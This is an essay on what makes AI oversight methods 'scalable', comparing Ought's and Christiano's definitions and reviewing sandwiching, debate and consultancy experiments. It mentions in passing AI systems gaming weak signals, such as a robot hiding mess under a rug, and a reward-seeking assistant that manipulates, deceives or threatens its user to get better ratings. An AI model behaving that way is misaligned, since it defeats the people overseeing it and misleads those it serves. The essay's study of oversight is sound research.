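# What it means for an oversight method to be scalable

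## Why people need help to judge the work of AI systems

Scalable oversight is a research problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Anyone who trains or relies on an AI system needs a way to tell its good output from its bad. An oversight method is a procedure in which people, often with AI help, judge or steer what the system produces. Researchers often call the methods they propose "scalable", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. One meaning comes from *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, an essay by Ought, a non-profit that worked on using machine learning to support human deliberation. In this sense, a method is scalable if its results get better as people put more work hours and better machine learning into it. People want such methods because ordinary checking fails on some tasks.

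### A question whose answer is hard to check

One of Ought's sample tasks is, in effect, "tell me how to invest $100,000 to do the most social good". Paul Buchheit, the founder of Gmail, asked almost the same question about a smaller sum, and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours replied in *What's the best way to spend $20,000 to help the common good?* (2015). Buchheit's candidates included the Gates Foundation, a hybrid car, a promising startup, the S&P 500, the US government and a school. The car saves some fuel, the shares might yield money to give away later, and the school might improve a few children's prospects, but no obvious unit measures all of these benefits.

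Professional grantmakers have the same trouble. Open Philanthropy's *technical and philosophical questions might affect our grantmaking* describes a comparison the foundation was able to make, between a grant to the Center for Global development, a think tank, and a donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that transfers cash to poor people. Staff estimated how many extra dollars the think tank's work would send to the global poor, so they could measure both options in the same unit. Most of the comparisons they would like to make across causes are less straightforward, and they acknowledge that the options may be incommensurable in a strict sense.

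Now suppose an AI system has written a well-organised, twenty-page answer that recommends one charity and explains why. The reader may still find the answer hard to judge. The charity's effects may take years to appear, and even then they may be hard to interpret. The reader could check some of the reasoning, but not all of it, because people usually consult experts who know more than they do. A good answer may also differ from a bad one only in some detail that a layperson would miss. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk by Ought, describes these difficulties and contrasts open-ended tasks with closed ones. In the board game Go, anyone can count the territory at the end and see who won. The $100,000 question is open-ended, like the task of designing a great board game, where the designer has to work out what "great" means along the way.

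When two solutions to a complex task both look competent, a person may well be unable to tell which is better. Ought goes further and claims this about complex tasks in general, which is too strong, because almost anyone would rank a reasoned case for a vaccination charity above a tip to buy lottery tickets. But as AI systems improve, more of the choices people face will be between answers that both look competent.

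The principal is the person or organization the task is done for, and whose interests define a good result. Here, that is the owner of the $100,000. The overseen system is the AI system that wrote the twenty pages. The overseer is whoever judges those pages, which could be the principal, a paid reviewer, another AI model, or a reviewer and a model working together. If the reviewer uses a model to check the report's sources, that model is a machine-learning component, meaning a trained model or learning algorithm that can be replaced with a better one without changing the rest of the method.

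### Learning from demonstrations and from ratings

Judging output matters during training as well as afterwards, because people's judgments are a large part of what AI systems learn from. Training uses these judgments in two basic ways. In training on demonstrations, people do the task themselves and the model learns to produce what they would have produced. In training on ratings, the model produces the output and people score it or compare it with another. Training then makes highly rated kinds of output more likely, often using a second model that has learned to predict the ratings.

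Developers can train a model first on examples written by people and then on people's judgments of its output. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes a 2021 project on summarising books that did this. People first wrote summaries of short passages, and a model learned to imitate them. People then compared different summaries the model had written, and the researchers used those comparisons to train it further.

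Training a model on demonstrations for the $100,000 question requires someone to write good answers. Ought points out that it is easy to make a long list of such questions, but nobody knows how to supply solutions of arbitrarily high quality, so the training data can be no better than what people can achieve. This matters, Ought said in a 2018 talk, because where people have automated some kind of thinking, machines have mostly gone on to exceed human ability, sometimes by a wide margin, and anyone proposing a method based on imitation needs to explain how it could do the same. A model that copies a thousand people may exceed the limit somewhat by combining things that no single one of them knew, but training it to copy doesn't reward it for giving a better answer than any the demonstrators would have given.

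Ratings relax that limit, since a person can recognise a better essay than she could have written. The new limit is how much better an answer can get before she can no longer tell. Ought objects that training on ratings optimises for how good an answer seems rather than how good it is. If raters like confidence and cannot distinguish a careful forecast of a charity's effects from a merely confident one, the model will learn to sound confident, and more training will make this worse. Ought sees the same substitution in Facebook's news feed, which can optimise for time spent on the page but not for what is most valuable to people, because only the time can be measured.

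Ought calls both schemes straw men because it does not expect anyone to use sophisticated algorithms in so simple a way. The argument is a reason to doubt unaided ratings on tasks that the raters cannot judge, but not ratings from people who have help, which most work on scalable oversight tries to provide.

### Too little time and too little skill

Raters can make mistakes because they lack time or knowledge. The two best-known definitions of scalable oversight correspond to these two problems.

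The first reason raised was a lack of time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) imagines a robot that cleans an office and should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. It could settle doubtful cases by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot keep asking. More generally, its designers care about how happy the user would be after inspecting the work closely for a few hours, and no user can spend that long on every training example. The designers therefore rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, which a robot can satisfy by hiding the mess under a rug. In this paper, scalable oversight is the problem of efficiently getting a system to respect "aspects of the objective that are too expensive to be frequently evaluated during training".

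Their main suggestion is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and reward. In this variant, the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, although its performance on all of them counts. Ignoring the attempts without a visible reward would make learning very slow, so the aim is to learn almost as fast as if every attempt had a score. A system might do this by learning to predict the missing rewards, by learning which easily obtained signals track the true reward and when they stop doing so, or by requesting a score where it would be most informative. As a simple example, they propose that a system learn Atari games from a small number of true rewards and otherwise rely on the score on the screen.

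All of this assumes that a careful, time-consuming judgment is correct whenever somebody makes one. That is reasonable when judging whether an office is clean, but much less reasonable for the $100,000 question, where a principal could read the report for a week and still misjudge it.

People may lack the skill to judge an AI system's work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills ...". Its example, taken from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is a language model that gives medical advice. The model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, but also much that is outdated or false. The challenge is for a group of people with no medical training to get it to give only appropriate advice, without consulting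 a clinician or the medical literature.

Cotra proposed studying oversight through sandwiching, so called because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who check the outcome at the end. Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, with answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge, and QuALITY, a reading test on short stories. People with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. The experiment was small, with 100 questions on each test and five participants per group. In each group the researchers left out one person who had done much better unaided than the other four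 (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY), because the design requires people who lack something the model can supply. The results show that an unreliable model can help people who need help on questions with known answers, which is encouraging but some way from supervising a system that no expert can check.

The reading test also shows how easy it is to confuse a lack of time with a lack of skill. Any fluent, college-educated adult should be able to answer the QuALITY questions after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. The researchers imitated a lack of skill by giving participants only five minutes. As a rough test, if many more hours would make an overseer's judgment reliable, the overseer was short of time. The owner of the $100,000 probably lacks both time and skill.

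Later authors often merge the definitions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) both credit the 2016 paper with the question of how to supervise systems whose abilities may exceed the evaluator's. But that paper's discussion of oversight is about a limited budget, and its cleaning robot has no such abilities. Bowman and colleagues may have encouraged the confusion, since they also cite the 2016 paper when they describe supervision of models beyond human level. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, does distinguish the burden of frequent human evaluation from the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour.

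People may run short of time to check AI systems' work before they lose the ability to understand it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) treats human effort as the issue for existing systems and predicts that the emphasis will change with artificial general intelligence, when designers may no longer be able to tell whether a system is deceiving them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think the volume of AI output will overwhelm human overseers long before experts are unable to understand it. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and a statement by Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also find more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects.

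This evidence is limited. One researcher's remark is only an anecdote, fewer comments per line need not mean more missed errors, and the problem would justify the new kind of audit that Bodkin and colleagues are arguing for. Still, the 2016 definition still applies to a competent engineer who could understand the code but has no time to read it, because that is the shortage it describes.

### What the definitions leave out

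Two common proposals for helping the overseer are debate and iterated amplification. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides between them. Iterated amplification trains a model to copy a person who has earlier versions of that model as assistants, then repeats the process with the new model. Both methods replace a judgment that the overseer cannot make with smaller ones that the overseer may be able to make. They remain mostly proposals, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a frontier AI company uses a protocol of this kind in production.

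Their proponents hope both will prove scalable, but the two definitions are of little use in checking whether they are. Amodei and colleagues want a method to make good use of a small budget of human attention, but a method could do that and still gain nothing if the budget doubled. Bowman and colleagues come closer, because they add in their introduction that supervision should "remain effective" after models reach broadly human-level performance. But they do not specify how much extra human work this may require, or whether the results should improve when the overseer's own AI tools do. Suppose some form of debate kept working with each new generation of models, but only if the judge spent ten times as long on every question. The definitions do not determine whether that method would be scalable.

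## The definition: results that improve as resources grow

By Ought's definition, a method is scalable if its results improve with more work hours and better machine learning. Debate meets this definition if judges reach better verdicts when they spend longer on a question and when the models improve. The definition doesn't limit the resources a task may use, so debate might still be scalable even if it took ten times as much of the judge's time with each new generation of models.

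Let Q(h, m) be the quality of a method's results on a task when people put in h hours of work and the machine-learning components have quality m. Results have higher quality if they serve the principal's interests better. In a May 2018 talk, Ought's speaker said that he usually includes "aligned" in the meaning of "scalable", so a method whose answers only become more convincing as resources grow doesn't count as scalable. Both Q and m are hard to measure, but treating them as numbers makes the definition easier to examine. Q is best read as an average over many attempts, since extra hours may occasionally produce a worse answer by bad luck.

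### Why Ought wants the property

If Q rises with h, someone who cares about a question can pay for more hours and predictably get a better answer. Ought sees this as one of the building blocks for turning thinking into a commodity. Most ways of buying thought don't work like that. Suppose the owner of the $100,000 pays one able person to spend two weeks reading, consulting experts and taking notes before sending in an answer. Paying her for longer helps at most until she has no more time to sell, and may stop helping sooner, because progress depends on how well she reasons and learns. Hiring a group gets around the limit on hours, but the group has to decide who does what and how to share what they find. Ought points out that adding people may stop helping beyond some point, or even hurt.

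"Predictable" is a somewhat stronger word than the definition justifies. If Q rises with h, the owner knows that another hundred hours should improve the answer, but she can't tell whether the improvement will be worth the fee unless she knows how steep the curve is. A method can satisfy the definition even if its curve is so shallow that nobody would pay for the extra hours.

Ought wants Q to rise with m so that people can plug in better algorithms and models as these appear and get better results, without redesigning the method or having to "keep up" with machine learning. A procedure built around one model's weaknesses doesn't allow this. For example, it might assign a reviewer to correct the model's arithmetic. If a new model makes no arithmetic errors, the reviewer has nothing useful to do until somebody redesigns the procedure. Ought also wants the improvement to continue past human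 ability.

Sometimes the two resources help only in combination. Suppose the scarcer resource determines quality, so that Q(h, m) is the smaller of h and m on some common scale. Hiring more people achieves nothing once the model is the bottleneck. It is unclear from Ought's wording whether such a method is scalable. The method improves if both resources grow, but the owner of the $100,000 may see no improvement, because she can buy more hours but not a better model than anyone has built.

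### Three strengths of the claim

"Gets better as resources increase" could mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in how much they demand.

The weakest requirement is that Q never falls as resources grow, so if h′ ≥ h and m′ ≥ m, then Q(h′, m′) ≥ Q(h, m). This excludes methods that get worse with extra people or better models, but it allows a method that recommends the nearest food bank whatever anyone puts into it. A method that fails the requirement is also easy to repair if somebody can tell where the decline begins. If a team's answers get worse after 100 hours, the manager can stop the work at 100 hours, and a larger budget then does no harm. But on questions like the $100,000 one, people find it hard to recognise the decline when it happens.

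A stronger claim is that Q rises without limit, meaning that for any score, some amount of resources will take the method past it. A method can keep improving without meeting this condition. For example, a method that scores 50 − 50/h after h hours improves with every extra hour but never reaches 50.

The most ambitious claim is that the method eventually matches any other way of doing the task. Ought tries to make this precise by asking whether there is a simple algorithm f such that, for every task x and every alternative method g, there is some number n for which f(x, n) solves x at least as well as g. Here n limits how many small jobs f may give to human workers, so it corresponds to h. The value of n can depend on both x and g, and it may be enormous. The definition also doesn't require f to keep matching g as n grows further, so a method could match every alternative at some budget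 and still get worse at a larger one.

If quality were a single score with no maximum, a method that rose without limit would also match every rival, because any rival's answer has a finite score. Few tasks have such a score. On a multiple-choice exam like the one Bowman and colleagues used, nobody can get more than 100%, so no method rises without limit, though one that answers every question correctly matches all its rivals. On open-ended questions, people can at best rank the answers, without measuring how much better one is than another. They could therefore renumber the scores to run from 0 up to 1, or from 0 upwards without end, without changing the ranking. The numbering determines whether Q has a limit, but doesn't affect whether Q falls or matches a rival.

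Ought concedes that its question about f and g is not a crisp technical one. The most serious obstacle is that people struggle to judge which of two complex solutions is better. Ought also worries about what f and g may already contain. If g can be any procedure, it could be one that happens to have the best possible answer written into it, so f could match every g only by giving the best possible answer to everything. If f can contain ready-made answers, it could succeed on some tasks without any thinking, which is presumably why Ought asks for a simple f. A fair comparison needs some restriction on both, and Ought doesn't supply one. Instead, it asks informally whether people can reach arbitrarily high quality on any problem by combining enough short pieces of work in the right way.

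### Three invented methods

Suppose we try three methods on the $100,000 question, using the same AI tools throughout. An imaginary perfect judge scores the answers on a scale with no maximum, and all the scores are invented. In the first method, a lone analyst works for as many hours as the budget allows. In the second, a committee adds members as the budget grows, and they all edit the same report. In the third, a relay, many people each do a small piece of the work and pass it on.

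| Method | 10 hours | 100 hours | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone analyst | 25 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Committee | 30 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Relay | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |

The lone analyst never does worse with more time, but she levels off at 50, so she meets only the weakest claim. Ten thousand hours is about five years of full-time work, and she has learned all she will well before then. The committee meets none of the claims. It does best at 100 hours, after which the members mostly undo each other's edits. If the chair knew this and stopped the work at 100 hours, the committee would level off at 50 too.

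The relay gains 15 points each time the hours increase tenfold. If that continued forever, the relay would meet all three claims on this scale, because its score would be 15 times the base-10 logarithm of the hours, which has no upper limit. Four results can't establish that the pattern will continue, because the score at 100,000 hours might be 75 or 61, and no finite set of results can show that a curve will keep rising.

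Even if the relay's score did keep rising, the relay could be a poor choice. Matching a rival that scores 90 would take it a million hours, or $30 million at $30 an hour, for advice about $100,000. An owner who can afford 100 hours would do better with the committee, which scores 50 to the relay's 30. "Scalable" describes how a method responds to more resources, but a buyer with a fixed budget mostly needs to know how good the answer will be at that budget.

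Ought will consider very large numbers of hours because it expects machine learning to take over much of the work later. But it warned in a 2018 talk that automating even 90% of the steps won't make a task practical if the number of steps grows exponentially, and that machines would have to take over whole branches of the work. The relay has a similar problem. If machines did nine-tenths of its work, the same human hours would cover ten times as much work, but that would add only another 15 points.

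### Methods that last as AI systems improve

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was on Ought's board by 2018, uses the word differently in *Scalable AI control*, an essay from his AI control blog that appears on Arbital. The essay is undated, but his post *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, published on 6 February 2017, lists it among his earlier posts. By "AI control" he means getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. A technique for this is scalable if it will keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. This excludes techniques that will eventually break down or that need continuous innovation to keep pace. The 2017 post requires a technique to work just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful.

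This can be called the durability sense of "scalable", and Ought's definition the resource sense. The resource sense is about giving the method more resources, while the durability sense is about the AI becoming more capable, whether or not anyone puts more resources into overseeing it.

Christiano gives two examples of techniques that aren't durable. Their results follow much the same patterns as those of the lone analyst and the committee, except that the power of the AI system increases instead of the hours. One is a self-driving car trained on an expert's demonstrations. Even if the car drives acceptably, it copies a person who takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights, even when she expects the car in front to brake, so it will add the same pointless delay. Better learning produces a more accurate copy, including the delay, so the driving levels off near human ability.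 A system that worked out its own way to avoid crashes, give a smooth ride and arrive quickly could keep improving.

The other example is a system trained by reinforcement learning, whose user presses a button to reward it when it does a task well. This works while the system is weak, but better learning eventually makes the results worse. Once the system is a world-class party planner, training on the user's ratings pushes it towards parties that merely look good to her. Christiano adds that the system pursues only the reward signal, so it may manipulate, deceive or threaten her to get more of it.

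Both examples also fail to be scalable in the resource sense if the learning system counts as one of the method's components. The two senses overlap here, which probably explains why people slide from one to the other. Christiano, like Ought, complains about having to do more and more work just to "keep up", which isn't surprising given his place on Ought's board.

Christiano points out that AI doesn't advance along a single scale of capability, so a technique can only be durable against a particular kind of progress. The Arbital essay starts with progress that is easy to foresee, such as faster computers, better optimisation and richer classes of models. For systems that learn from explicit feedback, its test is whether the technique would still work if the system optimised so well that it simply chose whichever output gets the highest reward. The test assumes that reinforcement learning,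 broadly understood, will remain dominant, which Christiano thought plausible but unlikely, and that nobody will get better at designing rewards, which he thought implausible. He defends both assumptions as a way of finding research problems, not as forecasts.

He guessed that doing nothing would scale to the progress that actually occurs. He expected that by the time people could build AI systems that do anything much, they would also be good at building ones that do what their builders want. If he was right, "do nothing" is a durable technique on the path he thought most likely. He compares himself to a car safety engineer, who would not stop work on the grounds that next year's model will obviously include all reasonable precautions. That is a fair reason to study less favourable paths, but a reader learns very little from the claim that a method is durable unless she knows which path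 the speaker has in mind.

### How much work a durable method may need

Almost no algorithm can move to a radically different setting without modification, so Christiano says how much adaptation he will accept. He would accept a technique that made future AI systems 1% harder to deploy, or one that needed a constant amount of work to apply existing AI techniques to new problems. A technique becomes a problem when it depends on insights that nobody has had yet, on an unknown and possibly large amount of extra work, or on an amount of work that is large compared with all AI research.

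In the 2017 post, Christiano separately asks that methods be competitive. Ideally, an aligned system would be as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means. More precisely, he would count a strategy as a success if the fraction of resources spent on alignment, including research and the extra resources needed to run the system, approaches zero as AI systems become more powerful.

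Suppose a developer's total costs rise from $100 million to $10 billion (again, invented figures). If alignment costs $1 million both times, its share falls from 1% to 0.01%. If the alignment cost rises to $10 million, its share still falls, to 0.1%, so the absolute cost can grow as long as it grows more slowly than the total. But an overhead fixed at 1% rises from $1 million to $100 million and fails the condition because its share doesn't fall, although the Arbital essay says that a 1% overhead would be great.

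The condition is stricter than Christiano's reason for it requires. He is worried about competition. If safe systems cost more, the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe. Preventing that would take domestic regulation and international agreements, which become harder to coordinate as the cost of safety rises. He also expects that society will be able and willing to pay something for reliable alignment. Most developers could surely accept safety permanently taking up 1% of their costs, but not 50%. A small, stable share should therefore be good enough, even if a vanishing one is better.

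### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose reviewers check the twenty-page report on the $100,000 by tracing its claims to their sources. More hours let them trace more claims, and a better search model finds the sources faster, so their verdicts improve with both h and m. Now suppose the conclusions of each new generation's reports rest on ten times as many claims, while better search tools only halve the time per claim. To keep their verdicts equally reliable, the reviewers need five times as many hours with each generation, going from 20 to 100, then 500, then 2,500. If the reports take no more work to write, checking takes up a growing share of the total work. The method is scalable in the resource sense, since more hours and better tools always help. It isn't durable in Christiano's sense, because the work it needs grows without bound, even though it requires no new ideas. The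 same is true of the debate that needs ten times as much of the judge's time with every generation, if the extra time improves the verdicts.

Arithmetic provides an example of the opposite case. Suppose an overseer asks an AI system for two whole numbers greater than one whose product is a given 300-digit number. Finding them may be very hard, but the overseer can check the answer by multiplying them with an ordinary computer program. However capable the system becomes, two wrong numbers won't give the right product, and the check takes the same amount of computation. The check is about as durable as a method can be. But more hours and better models don't improve the verdict, which was right the first time, so the check is not scalable by Ought's wording. This isn't a flaw, because the resource sense matters only where the results can improve, as they can on the $100,000 question.

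An overseer who rejects everything an AI system produces would also be hard to defeat, but would be useless. Christiano excludes this kind of overseer by requiring competitiveness. He observes that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, and the only question is how much they have to give up.

### Whether the demand is too strong

Ought thinks it reasonable to expect that its most ambitious claim is false. The claim is that people who each work for only 15 minutes could match any other method by combining enough of their work. If that were true, they could do as well as whatever institutions, systems and tools humanity may ever develop. They could also do any task that now takes a person years to learn, without having to learn it.

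A simple method might still match a sophisticated rival if its workers could discover the rival's approach and use it. Ought pointed out in a 2018 talk that people working in short steps can carry out any algorithm, just as a general-purpose computer can. If they fail at a problem, it will be because they could not find the right algorithm in short steps. But they can use part of their budget to look for one. A worker can first ask the others how to approach the problem, then ask them to carry out the approach they recommend. With a larger budget for the first question, the approach may change radically. Being able to carry out an algorithm is no evidence of being able to find it, so whether short contributions are enough for such discoveries is an empirical question.

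A different objection to Christiano's demands appears in the only comment on a repost of his 2017 essay, dated 13 January 2019 on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the LessWrong forum. The commenter argues that the requirements look very difficult to satisfy and don't seem strictly necessary for good outcomes. The commenter adds that even if the requirements are impossible, this may be very hard to discover, so researchers could spend years on useless work.

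The commenter's example is about security, which Christiano requires alongside competitiveness and scalability. A secure system must behave acceptably even in the worst case. Suppose researchers spend several years trying to build an AI system they know to be robust. Suppose also that this is impossible, but that every system anyone trains is robust enough in practice never to fail catastrophically. The researchers never succeed, and they never find a fundamental obstacle that would give them reason to stop. The same could happen with scalability. A form of debate might work for every model anyone builds and break down only at a level of ability that nobody reaches. Researchers would then have gained nothing from the years they spent looking for a method without that limit.

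Christiano did not answer the comment in the thread, but he had defended his requirements two years earlier in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*. He argues there that it is very hard to know in advance what is impossible. Until he sees a fundamental obstruction, he thinks there is a significant probability that the goals are feasible, or would be if researchers weakened them slightly. If there is an obstruction, he wants to understand it in detail, because that would improve later research and help people build institutions to cope with whatever alignment methods cannot do.

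This doesn't answer the objection, because Christiano describes what researchers gain if they succeed or if they find an obstruction, and the commenter's point is that they may do neither. An obstruction might not even be recognisable. A method could fall short because of many small drawbacks, with no single reason that a theorist could isolate and prove. The commenter doubts that theory or experiments would yield such definite knowledge, and thinks it would have to come mainly from conceptual thinking. The commenter is pessimistic about that too, but less confidently, because conceptual thinking has occasionally been very important.

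Christiano has a better argument elsewhere in the post. People easily become too optimistic about when a method that doesn't scale will break, and a strict requirement gives them less room to fool themselves. Christiano says that anyone who expects more computing power to make the problem easy later should be able to solve it now, or at least explain how the extra power will help. If the explanation is precise enough, it is itself a scalable proposal. This argument doesn't depend on whether the strict requirement can be met, but it does assume that researchers will use the requirement to examine proposals and won't refuse to work on those that fall short.

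Ought argues, more modestly, that even if the ideal is infeasible or incoherent, aiming for it may help people find methods that scale well in practice up to some limit. That is plausible, but Ought gives no example, and the ideal could also mislead people. For example, someone who cared only about the long run would choose the relay over the committee and get worse advice at every budget up to 100 hours.

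A weaker claim would often be more useful, such as that a method's results improve between 10 and 1,000 hours per question, with models from last year's up to the best now available. An experiment could refute that claim, but none could refute the claim that Q rises without limit. The weaker claim doesn't cover what will happen with models better than any in the experiment, which is what Christiano most wanted to know. Extending it to those models would still require an argument for why the improvement should continue.

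## What counts as a better result

Testing even the modest claim that a method improves between 10 and 1,000 hours requires deciding which answers are better. Ought judges answers by how well they serve the principal's interests, which include any preferences she has about how the answer was reached.

The quality of a result depends on whose task it is. If one owner of $100,000 cares about farm animals and another doesn't, they could reasonably rank the same two reports in opposite orders. Even identical reports can differ in quality. If one team of advisers got its figures by bribing charity staff, most owners would prefer the other team's report. Preferences about process can also rule out one kind of improvement, since a better model is no use to an owner who wants people to do all the reasoning.

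### Judging an answer can be as hard as finding one

Ought concedes that people struggle to compare complex solutions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to show that a method is scalable. If researchers could reliably compare solutions, they could ask many people for reports and keep the best one, so they would have much less need for a new method.

One solution Ought considers is to judge answers by what people expect they would conclude if they thought for longer. Suppose the owner prefers one report today but suspects she would prefer the other after a year of study. That seems a good reason to call the other report better, but her conclusion would depend on how she spent the year. A year alone in a library and a year among enthusiastic fundraisers might lead her to different charities, so she would need to say which kind of reflection counts. Ought points out that a process for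 ideal deliberation is more or less what it set out to find.

This is mostly a problem about evidence. One charity may do more good than another even if nobody can find out, just as a 300-digit number has factors before anyone discovers them, so the definition still has a meaning when nobody can apply it. But if the owner hasn't settled what she cares about, such as how to weigh animals against people, the only fact about which report serves her interests better may be what she would conclude after reflecting well. In that case, the definition itself depends on the missing process.

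*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the same difficulty about verifying oversight methods, and also asks what an overseer should do when an AI system trained with one of these methods appears to be misbehaving. The method may have worked and the system may have noticed something she missed, or the method may have failed and the misbehavior may be real. Her own impression can't settle which, since the developers used the method because they didn't trust unaided impressions.

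### Questions whose answers only the experimenter knows

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing questions whose answers they know and the overseer doesn't. This is the idea behind sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues tried in a simplified form. In the full design, non-experts work with a model, without help from experts, until they are convinced that it does the task reliably. The experts then compare the result with what they could have achieved by supervising the model themselves. If the non-experts fell short, the researchers change the oversight method and try again. They hope to develop a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, when no expert is available to correct them.

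The model in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment had 52 billion parameters and was not very good at either test by itself.

| Who answered | MMLU (exam questions) | QuALITY (timed reading) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
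| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The 36-point gain comes from the reading test, where the accuracy of a four-person vote rose from 50% without the model to 86% with it.

After each question, the researchers showed the participants the correct answer, an advantage a real overseer would lack, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removes a major difficulty of oversight, knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use. The participants weren't especially good at judging this. With the model's help, their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

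An answer key also measures less than Ought's definition requires, because a lucky guess scores as well as a careful argument. Some later work has returned to using experts as judges. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the user lacks the software expertise to fully specify what she wants or to check what she gets, and an expert who took no part in the work scores how close the output came to her intent.

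### Larger experiments

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the 2022 data and proposed a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. A person and a model working this way can outperform either alone, even if the person can't recognise a bad argument. The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, because hard questions would cause both longer conversations and more mistakes, and the reading test showed no such pattern. But the explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the team's advantage will shrink as models learn what the people know.

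They then ran two larger experiments on questions that participants were unlikely to know much about. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose questions so that the model's first answer was right on three of the four. After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its first answer. Some participants read the model's arguments for both sides before the conversation. This didn't clearly improve their accuracy overall, though it seemed to help on the questions where the model was wrong.

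The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then had about 20 minutes to research it on the web. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions and the freelancers on 74%, or 73% if they also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who did. On average, research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

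People can still improve the result when they work only on the cases where the model is weak. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had human and AI raters mark 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of the human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, the people were right on 71.3% and the AI rater on 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the people also saw search results and quotations.

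People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict and confidence along with the search results. As the raters improved with practice, even the search results stopped helping. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off because it gave nearly the highest accuracy on these same sentences, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. The "correct" labels came from more careful human raters, so if the AI rater noticed an error that they had missed, it was marked wrong.

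*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of debate on 507 people across five experiments. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. The researchers had about half the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The comparison group used consultancy, in which judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it. These judges' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

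The improvement is encouraging, but the final score may be no better than chance. The percentages appear to come from 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Pooling several judges' votes, giving more weight to confident ones, reached 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

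### A judge who believes everything

GPT-5.2 answered about 85% of Carro and colleagues' questions correctly before it read any debate. A person who copied its answers would have been right far more often than the people who judged the debates, so if oversight is measured by accuracy, copying counts as the better method.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives an extreme example of this, an imaginary method called OpenTrust. The AI system picks whichever answer it likes, and the judge believes it with complete certainty. In the paper's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time when it could choose its own side on a sample of school maths problems. A judge who trusted it blindly would be right just as often, and would beat weak judges who tried to work out the answers themselves. But OpenTrust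 involves no oversight. If a developer swapped in a model that lied nine times out of ten, the judge's accuracy would fall to 10%, although the method hadn't changed.

They also object to the usual comparison with consultancy. An adviser assigned a random side argues for the wrong answer half the time, so beating consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. The same objection applies to Carro and colleagues' comparison. A harder test is open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model.

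### How much an agent gains from the truth

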